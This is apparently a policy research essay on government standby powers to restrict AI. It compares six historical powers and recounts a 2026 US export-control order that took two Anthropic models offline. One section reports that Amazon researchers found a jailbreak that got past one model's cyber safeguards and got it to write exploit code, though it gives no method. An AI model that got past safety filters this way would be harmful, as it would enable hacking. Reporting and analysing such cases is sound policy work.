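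UN inspectors have been unable to enter Iran's nuclear sites since June 2025, and the restored sanctions have not changed that. The war that began in February 2026 makes it hard to say what the sanctions would have achieved alone. But snapback's designers made only the sanctions' legal return automatic. The parties to an AI agreement with a similar rule would need to appoint and pay inspectors before anyone invoked the rule, because a country that opposed the restriction could otherwise leave it unmonitored.

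### Inspections that no country has demanded

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member countries. Routine inspections cover sites that a country has declared, so the negotiators added challenge inspections to catch secret work elsewhere. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours.

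No member has ever made such a demand, though several have had reason to. The United States has formally accused Russia, Iran and Syria of breaking the treaty. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, Britain accused Russia of producing and stockpiling the agent. It asked the treaty's inspectors to confirm which agent the attackers had used, but did not demand a search of any Russian laboratory.

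Countries probably hold back from requesting challenge inspections because a search that finds nothing would help the accused. The inspected country can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive and can cover sensitive equipment. It could also demand an inspection in return. The United States weakened the power further with a 1998 law that lets its president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. Accusers have had less risky options, such as testing samples in a laboratory and imposing their own sanctions.

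The threat of a challenge inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure how much. Routine visits have kept the treaty's inspectors in practice, so a country that demanded a challenge inspection today could get a trained team.

### The bank-failure law in March 2023

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, US officials said they had been forced to choose between disorderly bankruptcies and bailouts. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress gave them the orderly liquidation authority. It allows the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to take over a failing financial company, keep its essential operations running and impose the losses on shareholders and creditors. For most companies, two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend a takeover. The treasury secretary then decides, after consulting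 the president.

On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank. It failed the next day, and Signature Bank failed two days later. Officials guaranteed all deposits at both banks, including those above the usual $250,000 limit, using an exception in a 1991 law rather than the orderly liquidation authority. The FDIC later set out to collect about $16 billion from other banks to cover the cost.

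The number of approvals can't explain this choice, because the 1991 exception needed consent from the same two boards and the same secretary, and all three gave it over a weekend. But officials had less reason to use the newer authority than "passed over" suggests, because it applies to companies such as a bank's parent, while the FDIC has separate powers to close the bank itself. Signature had no parent company, and Silicon Valley Bank's parent went through ordinary bankruptcy.

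Switzerland offers a clearer example from the same month. Its authorities had prepared a plan to restructure Credit Suisse under Swiss bank-failure law, but they feared it would spread panic, so they used emergency decrees to arrange a sale to UBS instead. An untested power to halt AI might look just as risky to a government in an emergency, especially if a phone call to a company's chief executive could achieve something similar.

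### A bank buffer that regulators change routinely

The same financial crisis also led to a power that regulators use regularly. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. When lending grows dangerously fast, national regulators can require banks to hold extra capital, normally up to 2.5 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. In a downturn they can lift this requirement so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

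A Bank of England committee sets the rate of the UK's countercyclical capital buffer every quarter. The buffer is extra capital that banks must hold in normal times and can draw on in a downturn. The rate reached 1 per cent in November 2018. The committee cut it to zero on 11 March 2020, as the pandemic began, and had raised it to 2 per cent by July 2023. British banks kept lending in 2020, but the government was guaranteeing many of the loans, so the effect of the cut is hard to isolate.

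Banks normally get a year to meet an increase in the buffer rate, while a cut takes effect at once. Regulators can therefore reverse a needless increase quickly, sometimes before banks have had to meet it. Because its meetings are scheduled, the committee also has to explain why it leaves the rate unchanged. The buffer is the closest of these powers to the adaptive speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model. A routine procedure does not guarantee use, however. The US Federal Reserve has the same tool and has never raised its rate above zero.

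### Draft registration since 1980

The United States stopped drafting men in 1973 and suspended registration two years later. President Jimmy Carter revived registration in 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, so that a future draft could start faster. Men have to register at 18. The Selective Service System, the agency that keeps the list, costs about $30 million a year and plans to deliver the first draftees 193 days after an order to mobilise.

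The president can't draft men unless Congress first passes a law allowing it, and Congress has not done so in any war since 1980. The draft registration list is therefore like a chip registry in a country whose government has no legal power to restrict AI.

The list's quality is also doubtful. Bernard Rostker, who ran the agency when registration resumed, told a national commission in 2019 that the system was "less than useless" because the list was neither complete nor accurate. Congress responded to falling registration with a defence act that became law in December 2025 and requires the agency to register men automatically from government records, starting in December 2026. Congress did not reconsider the draft, which last ended more than 50 years ago, and it kept for itself the decision to use the list.

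### Why officials used some powers and not others

The political risk of acting best explains the outcomes. Nixon's freeze was popular at once, and its economic damage came after the election. The three European countries faced criticism for restoring sanctions, but little more than they had already accepted by threatening to do so. A draft would be deeply unpopular, and a failed challenge inspection would embarrass the country that had demanded it. Halting AI might be popular with worried voters and very costly to investors, so the political risk of a halt could change quickly after an accident.

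Requiring few people to agree makes a standby power easier to use only if someone wants to use it. One president could freeze prices, and one participant could start snapback, but any of 193 countries can demand a challenge inspection and none has. Requiring a new law, as the draft does, is a much stronger barrier to using one.

Letting a measure take effect unless it is voted down also has limits, because it helps only after someone starts the process. It worked for snapback because, once the three European countries gave notice, opponents of the sanctions had to win a vote to stop them. Challenge inspections have a similar rule, but it has never mattered because nobody has requested one. A deadline may help more, because the three countries would have lost their power in October 2025 if they had kept waiting. An expiry date can prevent a power from lasting forever and also push officials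 to use it sooner.

Using a standby power's staff and equipment for other work seems to preserve them without making officials more likely to use the power. Chemical inspectors, for example, work every week but have never carried out a challenge inspection. Officials are more likely to avoid using a standby power when they have a milder or more familiar substitute, such as deposit guarantees in 2023 or volunteers for the armed forces.

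These explanations are tentative. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, and six cases cover at most six of them. There is also a risk of judging that a power would have been politically damaging to use simply because nobody used it. The six powers were chosen for their different outcomes, so they can't show how often standby powers lead to action. Larger statistical studies of emergency powers and sanctions are better suited to that. The cases can only disprove sweeping claims. The price freeze shows that a leader's stated reluctance is not a reliable safeguard, and challenge inspections and the draft show that governments don't always end up using the powers they have.

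### How the cases differ from AI

An AI emergency could move about as fast as the run on Silicon Valley Bank. Some proposals limit the computing speed of connected chips, but a forbidden training run would take only 28 hours at that limit. Among the standby powers, only the price freeze took effect overnight. Snapback took 30 days, an increase in the bank buffer takes up to a year, and a draft would take more than six months. Even a challenge inspection could leave a company several days to delete its records.

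AI development is also harder to observe than most of what these powers control. Shoppers could report an illegal price, banks regularly report their capital, and a run on deposits shows up within hours. Draft officials know roughly how many young men there are, even if their addresses are wrong. UN inspectors could measure Iran's uranium until they lost access. Secret chemical work most resembles a hidden training run, because ordinary buildings can conceal both and a search that finds nothing proves little. The resemblance is discouraging because nobody has used the power that covers secret chemical work.

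AI has fewer actors to restrict, at least for now. The freeze covered millions of sellers, registration covers millions of men, and US bank regulators oversee thousands of banks, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. But each of those companies has far more influence over the government than a shopkeeper had during Nixon's freeze. A worldwide halt would bind the countries that imposed it. Snapback restricted Iran and left the three countries that invoked it largely free, but the United States and China would have to restrict themselves and accept each other's inspectors, as members of the chemical treaty do.

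| Power | Who created it, and why | What activates it | Use and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US price and wage controls, 1970 | Congress, to fight inflation | The president's order | Used within a year; popular, but prices largely caught up after the controls ended |
| UN snapback sanctions on Iran, 2015 | Security Council, to enforce a nuclear agreement | One participant's notice, unless the Council votes within 30 days to continue relief | Used after ten years; sanctions returned, but Russia and China block UN monitoring |
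| Challenge inspections, in force since 1997 | Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, to catch secret work | One member's demand, unless 31 of 41 Council members stop it | Never used; any deterrent effect is unknown |
| US orderly liquidation authority, 2010 | Congress, to close failing financial companies safely | Two boards and the treasury secretary, after consulting the president | Never used; officials guaranteed deposits under an older law in 2023 |
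| Countercyclical capital buffer, 2010 | Basel Committee, to protect lending in downturns | A national regulator's decision, quarterly in Britain | Raised and released routinely in Britain; never raised above zero in the United States |
| US draft registration, revived in 1980 | President Carter, using an existing law, to speed up a future draft | A new act of Congress, then the president's order | No draft since; automatic registration due in December 2026 |

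## The 2026 export-control order against two AI models

None of those six powers concerned AI. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used a 2018 export law against two AI models, and Anthropic shut both off worldwide within hours. It was the first time the US government had used a standing power to take a frontier model away from its users.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it to defend their own systems.

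Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way of wording requests that gets past Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June in a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

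The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. Anthropic let the deadline pass. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

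Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement took effect at once and covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

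Lutnick seems to have wanted this result. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called him that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### The dispute about the danger

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He cited no specific evidence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said publicly that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

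Anthropic disagreed. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including weaker ones of its own and two from OpenAI, and all eight could do it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. This is consistent with Anthropic's test, because the test measured what this jailbreak exposed, while the official was worried about what the underlying model could do if someone found a better jailbreak. Anthropic itself had written in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that someone would probably find a jailbreak that opened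 up a wide range of hacking abilities. Whether that possibility justified a shutdown that evening remains an open question.

### What the 2018 law allows

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce has used them fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

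Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which are described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country.

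It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best reply available to Commerce, that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by distillation. But export rules let foreigners in the United States receive a program's machine-readable form, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it. If the possibility of copying does not make sharing that form an export, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

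In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the letter was public, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's authority at least plausible. He thought the law fitted model weights best. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign researchers inside AI companies. If he is right, the export law may be a firmer basis for slowing a model's development than for stopping the public from using it.

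A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

### No interagency review

Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review companies' export licence applications, but S&P Global (2026) reported that "is informed" letters do not require their sign-off. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments were CAISI's job.

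His explanation covers only part of the legal basis. Four members of Congress had asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

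Several agencies examined the models after the shutdown. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) rejected its first changes as inadequate, a US official told Axios.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access, two weeks after losing it. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed under export control.

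He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

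Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so the settlement inconvenienced users. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and computing power to test them.

### The executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. He had rejected a stronger draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version invites developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and decide which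 models the framework covers, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026).

Compliance with the executive order is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences for developing or distributing AI models (law firm Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, 2026). The Commerce Department instead relied on export law for that authority.

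No one has reported that OpenAI received such a letter, but it limited its next model at the government's request. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners that officials had approved, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. McNeal (2026) reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI called this a short-term step. By 18 July Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, was describing GPT-5.6 as a serious competitor for Anthropic's subscribers, so the limits had probably been loosened.

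A request carries more weight when it comes two weeks after an order. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. A person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime".

### The dispute with the Department of War

The administration had already used other standing powers against Anthropic. The Department of War wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using the models, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Herrera and Nolan write that no US business had ever received this label, which bars military contractors from using the company's models in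 their Pentagon work. Just Security dates the label to February, while *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) dates it to March.

Anthropic challenged the label in court and was still fighting it in mid-June. Rozenshtein called the label legally dubious and thought the export order had a better legal basis. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order as proof that his department had been right to drop Anthropic.

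### Too much power or too little preparation?

These events can be read as a sign that officials use their powers hastily, so giving them more is dangerous. Commerce acted three days after the models' release, on a legal ground it had never used, against a company the administration was already fighting. The department reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. A month earlier, Loesel (2026) had warned in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that government checkpoints tend to expand, citing China, where a light registration requirement for AI services became a licensing system.

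On another reading, the government had authority but lacked the expertise and procedures to use it well. There was no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the classified tests did not exist yet, and CAISI was small. Once specialists from both sides met, they agreed on a fix in less than three weeks. With a procedure in place, they might have done so while Fable 5 stayed online.

The government had some knowledge and expertise to draw on. Anthropic had told officials about the release several times, and the government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks. The NSA, which has many experts, was pushing for emergency export controls before the release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan describe. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that officials had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms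 company that officials suspected of ties to China.

Lutnick's stated goal also weakens the case that only preparation was missing. If he wanted the models offline, a power designed for AI would have let him take them down faster. Preparation would have changed the outcome only if it had changed his mind or required him to consult someone who could change it.

The argument that more power is dangerous also has a weakness, because the authority dates from 2018 and exists mainly to control trade. The government would have had it even if nobody had proposed standby capacity for AI. The worked example on the value of capacity assumed that a government without it never imposes a needless restriction. If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, that assumption is too generous to such governments. Suppose an unprepared government restricts AI needlessly in 5 per cent of safe cases and a prepared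 one in 10 per cent. Only the extra 5 percentage points then count against building capacity, and its net value rises from 4.2 to 5.1. Capacity is worth even more if preparation makes needless restrictions rarer.

### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful document would be any record of what CAISI told Lutnick before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but did not give the results. If CAISI concluded that the jailbreak was minor and Lutnick went ahead anyway, better expertise would not have helped. If CAISI had no time to test the model, or nobody consulted it, more staff and a duty to consult them probably would have helped.

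Results for other models would show whether the government applied one standard. If officials knew that GPT-5.5 could do the same things and restricted only Anthropic, they used the power selectively. If they had never tested GPT-5.5, they lacked information that a prepared government would have had. The four members of Congress also asked about this.

If the agencies have their tests and thresholds in place by the next emergency, the response will also be evidence of whether preparation helps. Another overnight shutdown without a technical finding would suggest that officials act hastily even when they are prepared. A narrower response, such as a deadline of several days to fix a specific flaw, would suggest that preparation helps. The handling of GPT-5.6 was milder than the order against Anthropic but is weak evidence of improvement because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company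 that refused.

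## Whether having the capacity makes restriction more likely

In June 2026 US officials restricted two AI models under a law written mainly for trade. Critics of standby capacity worry that purpose-built powers would make such orders more common. Their argument has five steps:

- Standby capacity makes it cheaper and quicker to restrict AI.
- Officials restrict more when restricting costs them less.
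- The agencies that run the capacity, and the companies that supply it, gain an interest in its use.
- Restrictions outlast the reasons for them.
- Some of the added restriction is therefore needless.

Supporters of standby capacity want restriction to become easier, and want officials to act in some cases where an unprepared government would do nothing. They disagree with critics mainly about how much of the added restriction would be needless, which is q in the worked example on the value of capacity.

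### Acting on weaker evidence

In that example, a restriction costs 20 and a real danger causes 200 in harm. With the capacity already built, a restriction prevents 180 of the harm, so it is worth imposing once the probability of danger passes 20/180, or 11 per cent. An improvised restriction prevents only 40, so the probability has to pass 20/40, or 50 per cent.

Even a careful, public-spirited official will therefore act on weaker evidence once the capacity exists, and will be wrong more often. Suppose the official faces 100 cases, each with a 15 per cent probability of danger, and restricts AI every time. About 85 of the restrictions will be needless, but the policy is still right because the restrictions cost 2,000 in total and prevent 2,700 in harm. A high number of needless restrictions does not prove that officials misused their power.

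Officials begin to misuse the capacity to restrict AI when they ignore some of the harm a restriction would do, for instance because it falls on companies or on patients who would have benefited from a later model. The table shows how likely the danger has to be before an official acts.

| Cost of a restriction to society | Cost the official considers | Official acts above, with capacity | Official acts above, without capacity |
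|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 11% | 50% |
| 20 | 5 | 3% | 13% |
| 100 | 100 | 56% | Never |
| 100 | 20 | 11% | 50% |

In the last row, the official should wait until the danger is 56 per cent probable but acts at 11 per cent. The closest evidence on whether real officials behave like this comes from emergency powers.

### Constitutions with stronger emergency powers

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt score constitutions on two scales. One measures how easily a government can declare a state of emergency, based on who can declare it, who has to approve it, and how many grounds the constitution accepts. The other measures the powers the government gains by doing so, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the media.

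At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, found that governments that could more easily declare an emergency did so more often after natural disasters, but not during political turmoil. Perhaps this is because few people object to declaring an emergency after a flood, so the procedure is the main obstacle, whereas a government that feels threatened will go through almost any procedure.

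Covid-19 allowed a fairer comparison, because it reached nearly every country at about the same time. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency over it. Bjørnskov and Voigt (*This time is different?*, 2021) followed 158 countries day by day and found that governments with more to gain from declaring an emergency were more likely to do so. Ease of declaring had no clear effect. One version of the analysis suggests that ease mattered in democracies, but the result disappears when the sample is limited to democracies.

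The paper concludes that governments sought power and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. That goes too far, since its own estimates show that governments were also more likely to declare an emergency as infections rose. Its simpler comparison is also less striking. Among democracies whose leaders had little power to rule by decree, 79 per cent declared an emergency whether the constitution gave them weak or strong emergency powers. Where leaders had more decree power, 41 per cent declared one with weak emergency powers and 60 per cent with strong ones.

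A count of emergency declarations also does not measure how much governments restricted people. India imposed a strict national lockdown by executive decree without ever declaring an emergency. Governments can use one power in place of another, so withholding a power designed specifically to restrict AI would not guarantee fewer restrictions.

*Emergencies* (2021), another study by Bjørnskov and Voigt, examines how governments use emergency powers, with data on up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011. Among natural disasters that affected similar numbers of people, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the government more emergency powers. Human rights also suffered more in countries where it was easier to declare a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power.

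Approval rules do not reliably prevent abuse. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or 13 per cent, unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration, possibly because the government had one more rule to break. During the pandemic, however, more permissive provisions were associated with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026, *Covid and the Constitution*).

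None of these studies can establish that the constitutions caused the behaviour. Countries with weak institutions may write stronger emergency powers and also handle floods badly. The studies also compare legal powers, whereas much of standby capacity is records, equipment and staff. Still, the pandemic results suggest that officials are tempted more by what they gain from a power than by how easily they can invoke it. If so, a power to stop all large training runs would be less tempting than a power to decide which companies may continue.

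### Ten times as many sanctions

US sanctions are an example of a government using a convenient power more and more. The Treasury can freeze the property of any person or organisation it puts on a list. That list grew from 912 names in 2000 to 9,421 in 2021, according to Morrison Foerster's *No Surprises, But Fascinating Statistics on the Growth of Sanctions* (2021), which summarises a Treasury review. Over the same period, the number of laws and executive orders authorising sanctions rose from 69 to 176. The average number of names per law or order rose from 13 to 54, so the government both created more powers and used them more heavily.

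The US Treasury wrote in *The Treasury 2021 Sanctions Review* (2021) that sanctions became "a tool of first resort" after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It quoted former treasury secretary Jack Lew's warning against using them too lightly. Conversable Economist's *The US Treasury Review of Economic Sanctions* (2021) raises the question of whether sanctions multiplied because they work or because they seem to have no downside when people want the government to do something. The Treasury did not try to answer this question.

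The growth in US sanctions doesn't by itself show that having the capacity made their use more likely. The United States also faced new terrorist groups, Iran's nuclear programme and cybercriminals in those years, and might have imposed many more sanctions even if each had cost it more. Comparing countries helps a little. Drezner, in *The Washington Post's Big Take on Economic Sanctions*, quotes the newspaper's finding that the United States imposes three times as many sanctions as any other country. That may be because much of the world's trade runs through the dollar, which makes US sanctions unusually powerful and easy to impose. But the United States also has more foreign commitments than most countries, which could explain some of the difference.

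More recent figures suggest that such a system does not always expand. CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026) reports that the US government added 3,135 names to its sanctions lists in 2024 and 1,764 in 2025, a fall of 44 per cent, although it had kept most of its powers. The Trump administration added only 74 Russians in 2025, whereas the Biden administration had averaged about 1,500 a year. It also imposed more sanctions over Iran than in any year since 2017. A ready-made system let each president act quickly on different priorities, which for Trump included putting less pressure on Russia.

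The Treasury's review mildly supports the claim that agencies favour their own tools. It listed the successes of sanctions and recommended more investment in the Treasury's sanctions staff and technology, but did not assess each of the 37 programmes. For AI, though, an interest in keeping the capacity differs from an interest in halting development. The staff of a chip registry would keep their jobs without a halt, and a company that sells location software would lose business if a halt reduced chip sales, so their interest is in permanent monitoring. AI companies have a stronger motive to seek restrictions, provided these fall on their rivals. IFP therefore wants governments to avoid regulation that could concentrate power in a few companies.

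### Higgs's ratchet

The best-known argument that restrictions outlast the reasons for them comes from the economic historian Robert Higgs. In *Crisis and Leviathan*, he argued that a series of national crises wore down the traditional barriers to the growth of the US government, and that the effects lasted long after each crisis. He called this the ratchet effect, after a device that turns only one way.

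Economists have mostly tested the ratchet idea on government spending, with mixed results. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined US federal spending since 1800. After he allowed for war-related spending and for each year's figure tending to resemble the last, only the First World War and the Great Depression clearly showed an upward ratchet. The unadjusted figures had also suggested one in the Civil War and the Second World War.

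Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2004), in *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, found a smaller ratchet in the mostly rich OECD countries between 1975 and 1998. Government spending rose as a share of the economy in recessions and fell only partway back in expansions. Durevall, in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*, reports some evidence of a ratchet in Britain, especially after the Second World War, but rejects it as a general cause of rising spending.

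Econlib (2014) quotes a critique by the economist Tyler Cowen, who notes that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet its government is among the largest in the developed world relative to the economy. Crises are therefore not necessary for government to grow, though they may still speed it up.

In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, published by History News Network, Higgs replies that his critics were wrong to treat the ratchet as a claim about spending alone, and wrong to reject it for not fitting every country and period. He has a point about spending, because a licensing rule can outlast a crisis and cost the treasury almost nothing. But the broader claim about government power is harder to test, since economists have long records of spending and no comparable measure of power.

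Governments sometimes lift restrictions, including sanctions. Over about two decades, the US Treasury added more than 12,000 entries to its sanctions list and removed nearly 3,000. The United States effectively ended its Syria sanctions programme in June 2025, after the Assad government fell in late 2024. Clearing out old entries is slower. Willkie (2026) reports that the Treasury removed 84 in July 2026 as part of an effort to modernise the list, which contains thousands.

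Repeated crises may leave less time for restrictions to lapse. Hall (2025) describes an extension of Higgs's model in which several emergencies, real or perceived, compound one another, and uses US nuclear weapons as the example. A series of AI accidents could have a similar effect.

Higgs's ratchet starts with a crisis, which can strike whether or not a government has prepared. Even if he is right that restrictions last, it does not follow that preparing for them makes them more likely. If crisis measures tend to become permanent, governments have more reason to design them well beforehand.

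### Oversight, and what unprepared governments do

Winter and Bullock call the critics' objection "giving the government a hammer". They would rely on Congress and the White House to supervise US agencies, and on the European Parliament to supervise the EU AI Office. They think it is short-sighted to prevent overregulation by deliberately weakening regulators.

White House oversight does little to prevent a restriction that the president wants, as Nixon wanted the 1971 price freeze. Congress could intervene, but a needless restriction might do most of its damage before Congress passed a law.

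Winter and Bullock chose to leave wider emergency powers off their list, so much of the objection does not apply to it, but anyone who wants a government to be able to halt AI still faces that objection. They acknowledge that some of the measures the government took or threatened against Anthropic in the Department of War dispute are ones people might want it to take in a genuine emergency.

A better reply is that governments without the capacity will restrict AI anyway, but later and more harshly. Winter and Bullock expect an unprepared government to regulate clumsily once people realise how much AI is about to change society. They write that better information makes an emergency response less heavy-handed. IFP worries that political pressure could produce "draconian" measures, and cites a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also block useful applications.

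If so, counting only the number of needless restrictions is misleading, because their size matters too. Suppose an unprepared government restricts AI needlessly in 5 per cent of safe cases, each time with a broad ban that causes a loss of 60. A prepared government restricts it needlessly in 10 per cent of safe cases, each time with a narrower measure that causes a loss of 20. The prepared government makes twice as many mistakes, but its average loss per safe case is 2, compared with 3 for the unprepared government.

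Evidence for the claim is thin. Bjørnskov and Voigt found in 2018 that countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies more often than countries with them, usually under ordinary laws. Governments evidently don't need a planned power to act. But the study made only a simple comparison and did not measure how harsh the emergencies were. Emergency provisions also limit governments as well as giving them powers, and those limits may explain why countries with provisions declared fewer emergencies. Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that a moratorium on building data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. A serious accident could change that, but so far the harsh response is only a prediction.

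### Can governments collect information without gaining power?

Winter and Bullock distinguish their reporting rules and model tests from "weighty substantive authorities" that invite abuse. The distinction is clear in law but less so in practice, because governments already have many powers of compulsion and often lack only the information to use them. A chip registry can therefore make restriction easier without adding any legal power.

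A 2025 US export-control rule shows how easily a government can expand restrictions once it has a list to build on. The Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations and people that need special permission to receive certain American goods. In September 2025, the department extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed organisation or person, without having to investigate and list each company first. By one estimate that CNAS cites, this could have raised the number of Chinese companies and people affected from about 1,300 to more than 20,000. China retaliated with export controls on rare earths, which led the two governments to agree within weeks to suspend both measures.

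Some kinds of information mainly help a government decide whether to restrict AI, while others help it carry out a decision.

| Information | Helps decide whether to restrict | Helps carry out a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of models for dangerous abilities | Yes | A little |
| Incident reports and whistleblowers' accounts | Yes | A little |
| Companies' records of how they use their chips | Yes | Partly |
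| Chip registry and location checks | A little | Yes |

Better tests should reduce needless restrictions, because they help officials distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. A registry makes any restriction easier to enforce, including a mistaken one, but it also lets officials stop one data centre instead of all of them. Most of Winter and Bullock's measures help officials decide whether to restrict AI, so Winter and Bullock are right that those measures carry little risk. IFP also recommends that the government track sales of US chips and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing without other countries' cooperation. Although these measures gather information, they would also make a restriction easier to carry out, so they are not necessarily safe.

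Legislators could create a chip registry but bar officials from using it to halt AI training without a further vote. Congress limits the draft list in the same way, since officials cannot draft anyone unless Congress votes to allow it. Legislators would have to write this limit into the law that creates the registry, because a promise by the agency would not bind a later president.

### How capacity could delay a restriction

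Standby capacity could also make restriction less likely. Some people want to restrict AI today because they think governments will be unable to do it later. If governments build the capacity now, that reason becomes much weaker.

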